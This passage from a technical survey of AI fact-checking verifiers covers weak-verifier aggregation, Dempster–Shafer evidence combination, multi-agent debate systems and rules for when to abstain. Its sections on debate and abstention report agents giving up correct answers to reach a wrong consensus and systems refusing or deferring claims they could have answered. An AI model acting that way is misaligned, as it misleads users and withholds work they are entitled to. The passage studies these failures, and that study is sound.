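The plain average in the table used fewer models than Weaver, so the gap between them isn't due to the weights alone. When both methods combined the same models, Weaver beat the plain average by 2.4 to 10.1 points. The case for weights is strongest when the tools differ a lot in quality, and the success rates of these models differed by up to 37.5 percentage points.

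Learning the weights from labelled data also worked well when labels were plentiful, beating plain averaging by up to 11.2 points. But with labels for only 1% of the data, accuracy dropped by 20.1% on average. Weaver does better with few labels because it needs them only to estimate the overall share of correct answers and to set the cut-offs that turn scores into votes.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues warn that Weaver may find the wrong solution unless most of its models are better than chance, and that a model that accepts 99% of answers when only half are right adds mostly noise. In one test, dropping the models that nearly always accepted or nearly always rejected answers raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%, and accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 52.0% to 72.7%. On mathematics problems, however, dropping only the models that mostly rejected answers worked better, so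 the right filter depends on the data.

Weaver also assumes conditional independence, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues found diminishing returns from extra models, which they attribute to shared biases on hard examples.

Choosing among 100 answers is easier than checking a claim in one respect, because Weaver only has to rank a correct answer first and can do so even if its probabilities are all too high. A fact-checker with a single claim needs to know whether claims rated 80% likely are true about 80% of the time. These results therefore show that estimated error rates can improve a ranking, but not that the probabilities are accurate enough to decide when to withhold a verdict.

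### Tools that may abstain

The original Weaver accepts only true or false votes, which is awkward for fact-checking, where a search may find nothing relevant. Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, used a version that also accepts "abstain". They asked GPT-5.4 to write 50 short programs for each of 26 design tasks, such as a bedroom with matching nightstands on either side of the bed. Each program measured the positions of objects in a proposed layout and voted true, false or abstain.

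The researchers labelled about ten layouts per task and dropped any program that abstained on more than 95% of the data. They also had to drop programs that did badly on the labelled layouts, because Weaver failed with its standard filter alone. Weaver then averaged an F1 score of 0.84 on room layouts and 0.79 on posters, compared with 0.79 and 0.62 for a majority vote among the programs that hadn't abstained.

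When language-model judges replaced the programs, Weaver lost its advantage. It scored lower than a majority vote in three of four comparisons and tied in the fourth. On room layouts that the judges read as text, for example, Weaver scored 0.25 and the majority vote scored 0.49. There were only four judges, three of them small models. They were poor at spatial tasks, so they may not have met Weaver's requirement that most voters be better than chance.

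The multiplication rule can include an abstention by giving it its own ratio. If a tool abstains equally often on true and false claims, that ratio is 1 and the abstention does not affect the result.

### Representing ignorance separately

A verifier can arrive at a probability of about 50% because its tools returned strong but contradictory results, as the three tools did in the running example, or because every search timed out. AVeriTeC has separate labels for conflicting evidence and not enough information, but a verifier can't determine which applies from the final probability alone.

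Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed in a 1976 book, represents ignorance separately from evidence for or against a claim. Each source divides a total of 1, called its *mass*, among the possible answers and sets of answers. For a claim, it can assign mass to "true", to "false" and to "true or false", the last of which represents ignorance. A search that timed out assigns all its mass to "true or false".

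The mass on "true" alone is the *belief* in the claim. Adding the undecided mass gives its *plausibility*, the highest probability the evidence allows. A source with 0.7 on "true" and 0.3 undecided gives a belief of 0.7 and a plausibility of 1, because it puts no mass on "false".

Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their masses and assigning each product to whatever the two answers have in common. Suppose a second source puts 0.9 on "false" and leaves 0.1 undecided.

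| | Second source: false (0.9) | Second source: undecided (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **First source: true (0.7)** | Contradiction, 0.63 | True, 0.07 |
| **First source: undecided (0.3)** | False, 0.27 | Undecided, 0.03 |

The rule discards the contradictory 0.63 and divides the remaining masses by their total, 0.37. This gives 0.19 for true, 0.73 for false and 0.08 undecided. A completely undecided source leaves the other's masses unchanged, so a timeout has no effect. A verifier can also keep the discarded figure as a measure of conflict, since it is high when sources contradict each other and zero when they are completely undecided.

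### Zadeh's example

In 1979 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave an example in which Dempster's rule seems to go badly wrong. Two doctors examine the same patient. One gives a 99% chance of meningitis and 1% of a brain tumour, and the other gives 99% for concussion and 1% for a tumour. The three diagnoses are mutually exclusive, so the rule discards the 99.99% of the mass on which the doctors disagree. That leaves 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 for a tumour, and dividing it by itself gives 1. The result is that the patient certainly has a tumour, which both doctors considered very unlikely.

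Defenders of the rule reply that the conclusion follows from the inputs, and that the mistake is to treat fallible experts as infallible. Each doctor ruled out the other's main diagnosis by assigning it exactly zero. If both are right about that, a tumour is the only diagnosis left. Multiplying the doctors' probabilities under Bayes' theorem, with equal starting odds for the three illnesses, also makes a tumour certain.

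Discounting, which is part of Shafer's own theory, removes the paradox by moving some of each source's mass to "undecided" before combining the sources. If we treat each doctor as 90% reliable, Dempster's rule gives about 47% for meningitis, 47% for concussion and 1% for a tumour, with 5% undecided.

Other researchers changed the rule instead. Ronald Yager's version adds the contradictory mass to "undecided". Didier Dubois and Henri Prade assign each contradictory product to the pair of answers that produced it, because they assume that one of the two sources is right. A third option is to average the sources.

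| Method | Result for Zadeh's patient |
|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | Tumour 100% |
| Dempster's rule after 10% discounting | Meningitis 47%, concussion 47%, tumour 1%, undecided 5% |
| Yager | Undecided 99.99%, tumour 0.01% |
| Dubois and Prade | Meningitis or concussion 98.01%, tumour or one of the others 1.98%, tumour 0.01% |
| Average | Meningitis 49.5%, concussion 49.5%, tumour 1% |

Each alternative has a drawback. With Yager's rule or Dubois and Prade's, the result for three or more sources can depend on the order in which the program combines them. Averaging does not raise the probability when independent tools agree. If two independent tools each put the probability of a claim at 82%, as A and B do, the average is still 82%, while multiplying their ratios gives 95%.

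The same problem can arise in a verifier when a claim has more than two possible answers. One tool might give a 99% probability that a photograph was taken in 2019 and 1% that it was taken in 2021, while another gives 99% to 2023 and 1% to 2021. A program that multiplied these probabilities would output 2021. When tools contradict each other almost completely, it is better to treat this as a sign that something has failed, for example that one tool received the wrong file.

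Dempster–Shafer theory doesn't prevent double counting, because Dempster's rule also assumes that the sources are independent. If a program enters the same report twice, with a mass of 0.7 on "true" and 0.3 undecided, belief in the claim rises from 0.7 to 0.91. Measured error rates don't translate directly into masses either, so a builder has to choose how much to leave undecided. Likelihood ratios are easier to justify for tools with known error rates, and the verifier can record separately which tools failed and which contradicted each other.

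## Debate between agents with different tools

A formula for combining results treats each tool's answer as final, whereas agents in a debate can revise their answers. Several model agents check the claim separately, then read one another's answers and can change their own. If they still disagree, a judge decides the verdict. When each agent has its own tool, evidence from one source may contradict an error in another, and the agents can search again to resolve the conflict. But a debate needs many more model calls, and agents can persuade one another to abandon a correct answer.

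### How Tool-MAD works

*Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents the same language model but different tools. One searches a stored collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web. Each search returns three documents.

In the first round, each agent writes a query, reads the documents it retrieves and answers "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", with an explanation. In later rounds, each agent also sees the other's last answer, but not the documents behind it, and can rewrite its query before searching again. For a claim about how many runs the baseball player Mel Ott batted in, the first queries found only figures for single seasons. A later query for the career total found it (1,860).

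The program gives every answer two scores:

- **Faithfulness** is the share of the answer's statements that follow from the documents the agent retrieved. If three of four statements do, the score is 0.75.
- **Answer relevance** measures whether the answer addresses the claim. A model writes questions that the answer could be responding to, and the program calculates how similar they are in meaning to the original.

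The debate stops early if both agents give the same verdict and both score above 0.7 for faithfulness and 0.8 for relevance. If this doesn't happen within three rounds, a judge reads the whole debate and each agent's average scores, then decides. Jeong and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at typical scores, since a stricter faithfulness threshold would have rejected many reasonable answers. Their text describes a check on each round's scores, but their pseudocode compares running totals with the thresholds, which would make the thresholds easier to pass in later rounds.

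### Results on four benchmarks

The tests used 200 claims from each of four datasets: FEVER, AVeriTeC, FEVEROUS and FAVIQ. FEVEROUS, like FEVER, is based on Wikipedia, and FAVIQ's claims come from questions people asked. Two of the competing methods are debates. In MAD, agents argue from memory, and in MADKE they share documents retrieved once before the debate. The table shows accuracy with GPT-4o-mini.

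| Dataset | Model alone | One agent with document search | MAD | MADKE | Tool-MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 62.0% | 62.0% | 71.0% | 72.0% | 73.0% |
| FEVEROUS | 37.0% | 24.0% | 36.5% | 66.0% | 71.5% |
| FAVIQ | 56.0% | 66.0% | 68.0% | 75.5% | 77.5% |
| AVeriTeC | 33.0% | 24.0% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 62.0% |
| Average | 47.0% | 44.0% | 52.9% | 68.0% | 71.0% |

Tool-MAD got 2 to 11 more claims right than MADKE on each dataset. On AVeriTeC, the 95% confidence interval for Tool-MAD's accuracy is 56% to 69%, and always answering "refuted" might do as well, depending on the mix of labels in the sample. With Llama 3.3 70B, Tool-MAD averaged 74.0% and MADKE 56.5%, but MADKE did worse than Llama alone (58.4%).

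Jeong and colleagues also swapped the tools for medical ones. When PubMed articles replaced Wikipedia, Tool-MAD answered 77.0% of clinical exam questions correctly, compared with 74.0% for MADKE. On PubMedQA, where a database of scholarly papers replaced the web search, Tool-MAD scored 29.0% and MADKE 21.5%. PubMedQA's answers are yes, no and maybe, so random guessing would do better than either system. The tools are easy to exchange, but the PubMedQA result doesn't show that the new combination works.

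Accuracy on FEVER rose until the third round and fell slightly in the fourth. Using the two scores to control the debate raised accuracy on all four datasets, by up to 4.5 points.

### What the scores can't detect

Correct answers had higher average scores than wrong ones on all four datasets, so the scores carry some information. But faithfulness compares an answer only with the documents the agent retrieved, so an agent that accurately repeats a false web page gets a perfect score. The score also counts all statements equally. An answer with three supported statements and one unsupported statement scores 0.75 and passes, even if the verdict depends on the unsupported statement.

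In one case, the Wikipedia agent repeatedly supported a claim about the classification of Stomatochaeta, while the web agent refuted it. The web agent's answers had higher faithfulness scores, and the final verdict was "refuted". Those scores measure how closely an agent's answers follow its documents, not whether the documents are accurate.

Another claim concerned the police department in Fort Myers, Florida. The web agent found that the police chief had recently died, which pointed to "refuted", but the reference label was "supported" because it dated from before the death. Each answer could match a correct document, so resolving the conflict required knowing which date the claim referred to.

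Agents can also agree on a wrong verdict. The stated goal in Tool-MAD's query prompt is "to reach a consensus with an accurate answer", and an agent that gives up a correct answer can end the debate early. The faithfulness threshold offers some protection because the agent must still base its new answer on its own documents, but documents that don't settle the claim may fit either verdict. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* cites earlier experiments in which agents abandoned correct answers for a wrong consensus. In one of them, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

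A verifier should save the verdicts from the first round of debate, because agreement is better evidence if the agents reached it before reading each other's answers than if one of them switched later. Even agents that agree in the first round can make the same errors if they run the same model.

### T2Agent: choosing the next tool with a tree search

Cui, Zou and colleagues, in *T2Agent* (2026), took a different approach to posts that pair a picture with text. A single agent investigates several possible problems, such as a false text, a manipulated image or a picture that doesn't match its caption. Each possibility is a branch of a search tree, and the program repeatedly decides which branch to pursue:

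priority = value / (visits + 1) + C × √(ln(parent's visits + 1) / (visits + 1))

The first term favours branches that have scored well, and the second favours branches the program has rarely tried. The constant C sets the balance between them. Within a branch, the model picks a tool, reads the result and picks the next one. A language model then scores the reasoning and the confidence of the conclusion, and these scores update the branch's value.

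In one example, the caption described a bust of Queen Nefertiti in Berlin's Neues Museum. The agent's first attempt to check the text was inconclusive. A search with different keywords found confirmation on Wikipedia that the bust is in the museum, so the program closed the text branch. It then examined the picture, which showed a man, and labelled the post a mismatch.

In T2Agent, a confident finding of forgery in any branch ends the search. This is the "any refutation wins" rule again, so one confident false alarm is enough to reject a genuine post. If no branch produces such a finding, T2Agent combines the branches as if their evidence were independent. Suppose the probability of a problem is 10% for the text, 10% for the image and 40% for the match between them. The probability that all three are fine would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 49%. But T2Agent takes the cube root of this, which gives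 79%, and compares it with the highest probability of a single problem, 40%. The 79% is a score for choosing a label, and it overstates the probability that the post is genuine.

On 1,000 posts from the benchmark MMFakeBench, T2Agent with GPT-4o chose the right category 75.3% of the time. MMD-Agent, which checks the text, the image and whether they match in a fixed order, was right 61.6% of the time. On a second benchmark, AMG, T2Agent scored 57.9% and MMD-Agent 30.6%. However, 575 of AMG's 973 test posts are real, so a program that called every post real would score 59.1%, slightly higher than T2Agent. T2Agent did recognise some of the rarer categories, as its macro-F1 of 0.51 shows.

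An ablation with the small model GPT-4.1 nano tested the extra tools and the tree search separately and together. The tools alone raised MMD-Agent's accuracy from 42.4% to 45.9%, the tree search alone raised it to 53.4%, and both together raised it to 56.9%. With GPT-4o, the MMFakeBench test cost $1,637 using the tree search and $344 using MMD-Agent, so part of the tree search's benefit may come from doing more checks rather than choosing them better.

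### One agent for each document

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes MADAM-RAG, which gives each agent a different retrieved document instead of a different tool. Each agent answers the question from its document alone. An aggregator, another model call, summarises the answers and explains which ones seem reliable. The agents read this summary and can revise their answers, for up to three rounds.

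When each document is assigned its own agent, a document that conflicts with the rest still has an agent arguing for it. The aggregator can also keep two answers when both are right. If one document gives the basketball player Michael Jordan's birth year and another gives that of a professor with the same name, the final answer can include both.

The baseline below is the same model reading all the documents in one prompt. A response counts as correct only if it contains every right answer and no wrong ones.

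| Model | Misinformation (FaithEval): one prompt / MADAM-RAG | Ambiguous names (AmbigDocs): one prompt / MADAM-RAG | Both, plus irrelevant text (RAMDocs): one prompt / MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% / 43.1% | 54.2% / 58.2% | 32.6% / 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5% / 57.7% | 41.2% / 52.7% | 20.6% / 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% / 38.5% | 51.5% / 63.0% | 25.0% / 28.0% |

MADAM-RAG outperformed the other methods in every comparison, but it used several times as many model calls. Its accuracy fell as the researchers added more false documents, each of which brought another agent arguing for the wrong answer.

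A later reimplementation in *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026), using GPT-5-mini, did much worse. It was tested on 921 questions for which the search had found a document with the right answer. Without any planted misinformation, it answered 56.6% correctly, while a single prompt with the same ten documents reached 92.0%. In 41.4% of cases it offered several answers without choosing or gave none. Korn's agents read one another's full answers instead of the aggregator's summary, which may have contributed. Another reason may be that each document gets an agent, even though most documents retrieved for a simple question don't contain the answer.

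### More roles with the same evidence

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* tested whether extra roles help when no agent can search, using fixed evidence packets for 300 AVeriTeC claims. Each packet mixed the annotators' evidence with passages written for other claims. The sample contained 105 supported claims, 105 refuted claims and 45 for each of the two rare labels.

The researchers compared single judges, a vote and a procedure they call a Tribunal. In the Tribunal, an Advocate and a Challenger separately propose findings with exact quotations. Code checks that the quotations exist. An Auditor then judges what each quotation shows, without knowing who proposed it or what it is supposed to prove. Code admits a finding if the Auditor's reading matches the proposal and no rule blocks the finding. It then derives the verdict from the admitted findings.

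| Procedure | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 9-billion-parameter judge | 186 | 3,754 |
| 27-billion-parameter judge | 156 | 3,824 |
| Majority of five readings by the smaller judge | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal with the smaller model | 164 | 17,244 |
| Tribunal with the larger model | 156 | 16,709 |
| Smaller judge, overruled whenever its Tribunal reaches a verdict | 195 | about 21,000 |

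The vote combined five answers from the same judge, each given with the passages in a different order. It gained about three points, as much as the judge and Tribunal together, at a similar cost. The confidence interval for the gain from the judge with the Tribunal touches zero.

When the Tribunal reached a verdict, it was right 78% of the time, slightly more often than the judge. Its main weakness was that it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the judge had gotten right. One claim put tourism at 24% of Kenya's GDP, while the evidence gave figures of 8.2% to 10.9%. The Auditor in the larger model's Tribunal agreed that this refuted the claim, but a rule blocked the finding because the claim didn't name a year.

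The larger judge often abstained because it read claims more literally. In one case, a passage reported that two men received eight months in prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The smaller judge labeled this as support, but the larger one answered "not enough information" because the passage didn't repeat the men's names.

The choice of Auditor largely determined the outcome. Tribunals with the same Auditor ended the same way on 85% to 95% of claims, even when different models proposed the findings. Tribunals with the same proposers but Auditors of different sizes ended the same way on 72% to 75%. An Auditor from another model family didn't reduce the errors shared with the judge.

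In another test, the researchers removed the annotators' evidence and left only the passages written for other claims. The smaller judge still returned a verdict other than "not enough information" on 43 of the 300 claims, and its Tribunal did so on 38. For example, the Tribunal refuted the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals by citing a real but unrelated quotation about a prank website called React 365.

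This study tests extra roles more than debate, because the Advocate and Challenger never answer each other. The Tribunal was also at a disadvantage on the 45 conflicting claims because it needed admitted findings on both sides, and it got none of these claims right. The four models were small and compressed, with reasoning switched off, and the researchers had developed the prompts with the smallest one. Their evidence was the annotators' short answers, which are easier to read than web pages.

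### New evidence or discussion

The clearest evidence about the source of Tool-MAD's gain comes from an ablation that used the same debate procedure for every pair of agents and varied only their tools. The results are averages over the four datasets.

| Tools of the two agents | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.8% |
| Web search for one agent | 55.1% |
| Wikipedia for one agent | 61.1% |
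| Web search for both | 62.9% |
| Wikipedia for both | 63.3% |
| Wikipedia for one, web search for the other | 71.0% |

GPT-4o-mini alone scored 47.0%, so debate without tools (MAD) added about 5 points. Giving both agents the same tool added another 11 points, and giving them different tools added 8 more. Most of the improvement therefore depended on outside evidence. MAD lowered Llama's average from 58.4% to 45.9%, so the benefit of debate without tools also varied with the model.

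Searching with new queries improved accuracy less than adding a second source. When the agents searched for the original claim in every round instead, accuracy fell by 2.5 points on FEVEROUS, 2.0 on FEVER and 1.0 on AVeriTeC, and didn't change on FAVIQ. The tracing study by Pavlíček and colleagues also found little benefit from extra searches.

Jeong and colleagues didn't test a single model that read the documents from both tools without a debate. Their single agent with document search scored 44.0%, against 63.3% for two debating agents with the same kind of tool. But it also did worse than the model without any search, so the gap may reflect a weak baseline rather than a benefit of debate. *Multimodal Collaborative Debate for Zero-Shot Time Series Reasoning* (2026) includes a fairer comparison for questions about time series. Simpler methods with the same tools did worse than its debate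 system, so the debate procedure itself seems to have helped there.

MADAM-RAG's ablation measures the effect of discussion more directly, because the documents stay the same in every round. On FaithEval, Wang and colleagues credit the aggregator with 19 points of accuracy and the extra rounds with 5.3. Without the aggregator, the program joins all the agents' answers, so one agent repeating a false document spoils the result unless the others persuade it to change. In that setup, going from one round to three added 21.1 points.

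Discussion may help mainly by spreading evidence between agents. In Tool-MAD and MADAM-RAG, agents can learn from each other's answers about documents they haven't seen, whereas all the roles in the Tribunal read the same packet. The agents also have to see that the evidence conflicts. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (Khan, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three debating agents that answered questions from a shared memory containing planted contradictions. The agents' F1 score was 0.116 when the memory returned only its top-ranked fact, and 0.456 when it returned all the conflicting facts, at almost the same cost.

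Before adopting a debate, a builder should give the documents from all the tools to a single judge, first running it once and then running it five times and taking the majority vote. If the debate is no more accurate than the vote, the verifier needs the extra tools but not the debate.

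## When to withhold a verdict

A formula, a vote or a debate will produce an answer even when the evidence is weak, so a verifier also needs a rule for when an answer is good enough to give as a decisive verdict. The best rule depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm each kind of error does. In several published tests, letting systems abstain helped less than the headline figures suggest, partly because they chose the wrong claims to abstain on.

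### Coverage and selective accuracy

Coverage is the share of claims that receive a decisive verdict, and selective accuracy is the share of those verdicts that are correct. If a verifier decides 80 of 100 claims and gets 76 of those 80 right, its coverage is 80% and its selective accuracy is 95%. Its selective risk, the share of decisive verdicts that are wrong, is 5%.

A verifier with a confidence score can trade coverage for lower selective risk by deciding only the claims that score above some threshold. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage at every threshold. Suppose a verifier ranks ten claims from most to least confident and is wrong on the seventh, ninth and tenth. Its selective risk is 30% if it decides all ten, 12.5% if it decides the top eight and zero if it decides the top five.

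Abstaining helps here because the errors are near the bottom of the ranking. If they were spread evenly, the curve would be flat. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check citations, includes such a case, in which abstaining didn't lower the false-positive rate. The rate for bibtex-updater, which looks references up in databases, was 5.1% over all references and 5.6% over those it didn't abstain on.

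A high selective accuracy is hard to interpret without the coverage. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, the 9-billion-parameter judge decided 68% of the claims and was right on 75% of those, while the 27-billion-parameter judge decided 49% and was right on 81%. These figures count "conflicting evidence" as a decision. The smaller judge might also have reached 81% if it had dropped its least certain verdicts. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares methods at matched coverage, adjusting the threshold of one until both answer the same share of questions. A third judge, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, decided 26% of the claims and was right on 72% of those, so it did worse than the 9-billion-parameter judge on both measures.

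Selective accuracy also doesn't show whether the evidence supported a verdict. When the researchers removed the annotators' evidence, the 27-billion-parameter judge still gave a verdict on 21 of the 300 claims. Of these verdicts, 17 (81%) matched the reference label, the same rate as with the evidence. The judge may have learned the answers in training, or the remaining passages, which were on related topics, may have contained hints.

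### A rule based on costs

The standard rule for choosing the thresholds goes back to a 1970 paper by Chow, according to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026). It compares the expected cost of each possible answer. Suppose that calling a false claim true costs 10, calling a true claim false costs 4, and abstaining costs 1, perhaps because a person then has to check the claim. If the claim is true with probability *p*, the expected costs are

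"supported": 10 × (1 − p)

"refuted": 4 × p

abstaining: 1

If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, "Supported" has a lower expected loss than abstaining when 10 × (1 − *p*) is less than 1, or when *p* is above 90%. "Refuted" has a lower expected loss than abstaining when 4 × *p* is less than 1, or when *p* is below 25%. Between these thresholds, the verifier should abstain. If both errors have a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of *c*, the thresholds are 1 − *c* and *c*. This is the form of Chow's rule that *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives.

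Only the ratios between the penalties matter. If the penalty for abstaining were 2 instead of 1, the thresholds would move to 80% and 50%. If it were 3, the verifier should never abstain, because the better of the two decisive verdicts never has an expected penalty above 2.86.

The next table applies the original costs to the probabilities calculated earlier for tools A, B and C, with even starting odds.

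| Results | Probability that the claim is true | Cost of "supported" | Cost of "refuted" | Cost of abstaining | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B support independently, C refutes | 52% | 4.8 | 2.1 | 1 | Abstain |
| A and B read the same page, C refutes | 19% | 8.1 | 0.8 | 1 | Refuted |
| A and B support independently, C times out | 95% | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1 | Supported |
| A and B read the same page, C times out | 82% | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1 | Abstain |

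The first and third rows could describe the same claim. The verifier abstains if C works and refutes the claim, but calls the claim true if C times out, even though it then has less evidence.

The table leaves out the option of calling C again. At 95%, there is a 91% chance that C would support the claim, which would almost eliminate the risk, and a 9% chance that C would refute it, in which case the verifier would abstain, for a loss of 1. A successful second call therefore lowers the expected loss from 0.47 to 0.12, so it is worth making if the call itself adds less than about 0.35, roughly a third of the loss from abstaining.

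The probabilities are also uncertain. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. But an error changes the verdict only if it moves the probability across a threshold. With plausible error rates for C, the 52% in the first row could be from 31% to 70%, and the verifier should abstain over that whole range.

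The verdict after the timeout is more fragile. The verifier should abstain if the errors of A and B have a correlation above one third, because their joint support then leaves the probability below 90%. It should also abstain if it starts from AVeriTeC's probability of 29% instead of 50%, because the probability then reaches only 89%.

A builder can account for such errors by tuning a separate threshold for each label on test data, as *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes. If the costs are unknown, the 2018 paper's method limits how often the program may abstain on each of the two classes.

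### Six deferred claims

Dekun Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested a verifier that could answer "uncertain". Evidence Chain Evaluation lets GPT-5.4 use web search, two search tools for scholarly papers and a code runner for up to eight rounds. It has no formula for abstaining, so the model decides whether the evidence is sufficient. The test used 95 claims, 57 true and 38 false, on subjects such as medicine, history and common misconceptions.

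| Method, all with GPT-5.4 | Claims decided | Errors | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 95 | 3 | 96.8% |
| Web search | 95 | 2 | 97.9% |
| Evidence Chain Evaluation | 89 | 2 | 97.8% |

Evidence Chain Evaluation reached a selective accuracy of 97.8% by deferring six of the 95 claims, but plain web search decided all 95 and made the same number of errors, two. Web search must therefore have been right on at least four of the six deferred claims. If the two systems' errors are equally serious, abstaining left six claims undecided with no benefit.

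Abstention helps only if the system would often get the deferred claims wrong. A researcher could test this by forcing Evidence Chain Evaluation to decide the six claims it deferred and counting its errors. Another test would let the search system drop its six lowest-confidence claims, then compare the two systems on the 89 claims each has left.

Yang argues that the six deferrals show caution about weak evidence, because the system had marked the evidence for five of them as web pages, news or forums. But it marked the evidence for most of the other claims the same way. The test left little room for improvement, because the model was right on 92 claims without any tools. Each system made only two or three errors, which is too few to show which one is more reliable. Yang acknowledges that the benchmark is small and that the search system was better overall.

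### Abstention on scientific claims

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) uses an explicit confidence score. A language model splits a scientific claim into conditions and marks the critical ones. A smaller model then scores how strongly each evidence sentence supports or contradicts each condition. The claim is refuted if any critical condition is contradicted, and supported if all critical conditions are supported. Otherwise, the verdict is "not enough information".

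The program can also withhold any of these three labels if its confidence is too low. Other systems often merge such abstentions with "not enough information", which describes the evidence rather than the program's confidence in its label.

The researchers conclude that abstention reduces risk substantially and matters more than the choice of model. Their results at 90% and 80% coverage are weaker than this conclusion suggests. On the SciFact dataset, Mistral Large's error rate was 59.5% at full coverage, when the program answered everything, 54.9% at 90% coverage and 50.6% at 80%. On PubMedQA, all six models had higher error rates at 90% and 80% coverage than at full coverage. GPT-4o-mini's, for example, rose from 51.5% at full coverage to 54.2% at 90% and 56.0% at 80%.

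The confidence score may be the problem. It depends only on the critical condition with the clearest evidence, so it can be high even if the program found no evidence about the others.

Another weakness of the SciFact results is that they may show only how often the program recognised missing evidence, not how well it separated true claims from false ones. All six models have the accuracy and macro-F1 scores one would expect if every test claim had the reference label "not enough information". A version that skipped the evidence check and always gave a noncommittal answer was also perfectly or almost perfectly accurate.

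Abdaljalil and colleagues assume that supporting a false claim is worse than refuting a true one and that abstaining carries no penalty. With no penalty for abstaining, Chow's thresholds move to 100% and 0%, so the program would abstain whenever it wasn't certain. The researchers avoid this by fixing the coverage and measuring the risk at that level. This is also practical for an organisation that knows how many claims its staff can check by hand.

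### Whether disagreement is a reason to abstain

Researchers disagree about what an agent should do when its sources contradict each other. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires it to stop and report the conflict. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asked. The other task has a single change that makes this wrong, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

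In one task, the user asks the agent to confirm that a presentation on privacy law is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. The file's metadata gives the version as 2024, but the official registry gives 2025. The agent fails the task if it silently picks one year and writes the briefing, or if it stops without telling the user about the conflict.

An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that chooses at random would score at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight categories, with an average of 28% and a best score of 40%. Tool failures were easier, at about 56%.

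The agents usually had the information they needed to abstain. In the three categories where the problem appeared only after a tool call, 74% of the failures to abstain came after the agent had seen the problem in a tool result. Models that were good at completing tasks were not reliably better at abstaining. Current models may do better than those tested, the newest of which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

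Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, a revised version of a paper from December 2025, argue that a system that refuses whenever sources disagree is no better than one that ignores the disagreement, because a suitably limited answer is often possible. They sort document sets into five types:

- no conflict
- complementary information
- conflicting opinions or research results
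- outdated information
- misinformation

If one document is outdated or false, the system should give the correct answer. If experts disagree, it should summarise both sides.

In one benchmark of 736 questions, 304 have documents with conflicting opinions, outdated information or misinformation, but only 128 of the 736 require a refusal. A program that refused at every such conflict would therefore refuse at least 176 questions it should answer.

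In one study, researchers trained four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to write out their reasoning in a fixed order. The model judges each document, names the type of conflict, and then answers or refuses. Training raised the F1 score for refusals from at most 0.429 to at least 0.826. The trained models were right about whether to answer or refuse 92.7% to 97.6% of the time, compared with 82.6% for always answering.

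Recognising the type of conflict doesn't seem to explain this gain. When Mishra and colleagues gave the models the correct type, the share of right decisions changed by at most 0.4 points on average. Part of the gain may come from the models learning what questions from the Trust-Align collection look like, since it supplied all 128 refusal questions in the test and also refusal examples for training.

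Much of the dispute comes from the difference between the tasks. The agents tested by Liu and colleagues can send money or cancel a flight, and explaining the conflict later doesn't undo those actions. The models tested by Mishra and colleagues only write an answer, which can describe the conflict. Neither study supports resolving a conflict without mentioning it when the reader needs to know about it.

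A fact-checking verifier can give a verdict and still disclose that its tools disagreed. Under the cost rule, disagreement affects the verdict only by changing the probability that the claim is true. When A and B support the claim after reading the same page and C refutes it, that probability is 19%, which is low enough for "refuted". The explanation should still mention that two tools supported the claim and why the verifier gave them less weight. If the verdict would trigger an irreversible action, a wrong verdict does more harm, so the thresholds should be stricter.

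### Verdicts with a machine-checked proof

EG-VAR, the system in Ren's *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026), answers only if it can prove its answer from tool records. A typical question is how many more goals one team scored than another, according to a table. The system first translates the question into a statement in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A language model then calls tools that read cells or calculate totals. The program records each result, and only it can add these records to the proof. The model proposes an answer and a proof, and Lean checks every step. If no proof passes within the step limit, EG-VAR abstains.

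Ren tested EG-VAR on 120 questions about tables, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Given a correct Lean translation in advance, EG-VAR answered all 120 correctly. The same model answered 114 correctly with the same tools but no proof, and 107 with only the table.

In practice, the model also has to translate the question, and a valid proof of a mistranslated question gives a wrong answer. When Sonnet did the translation, EG-VAR answered 112 questions and gave no answer to the other 8. 101 answers matched the reference, 4 were wrong because of translation errors, and 7 involved ambiguous questions or mistakes in the benchmark. EG-VAR matched fewer reference answers than the simpler system with the same tools, but its proofs make the remaining errors easier to trace.

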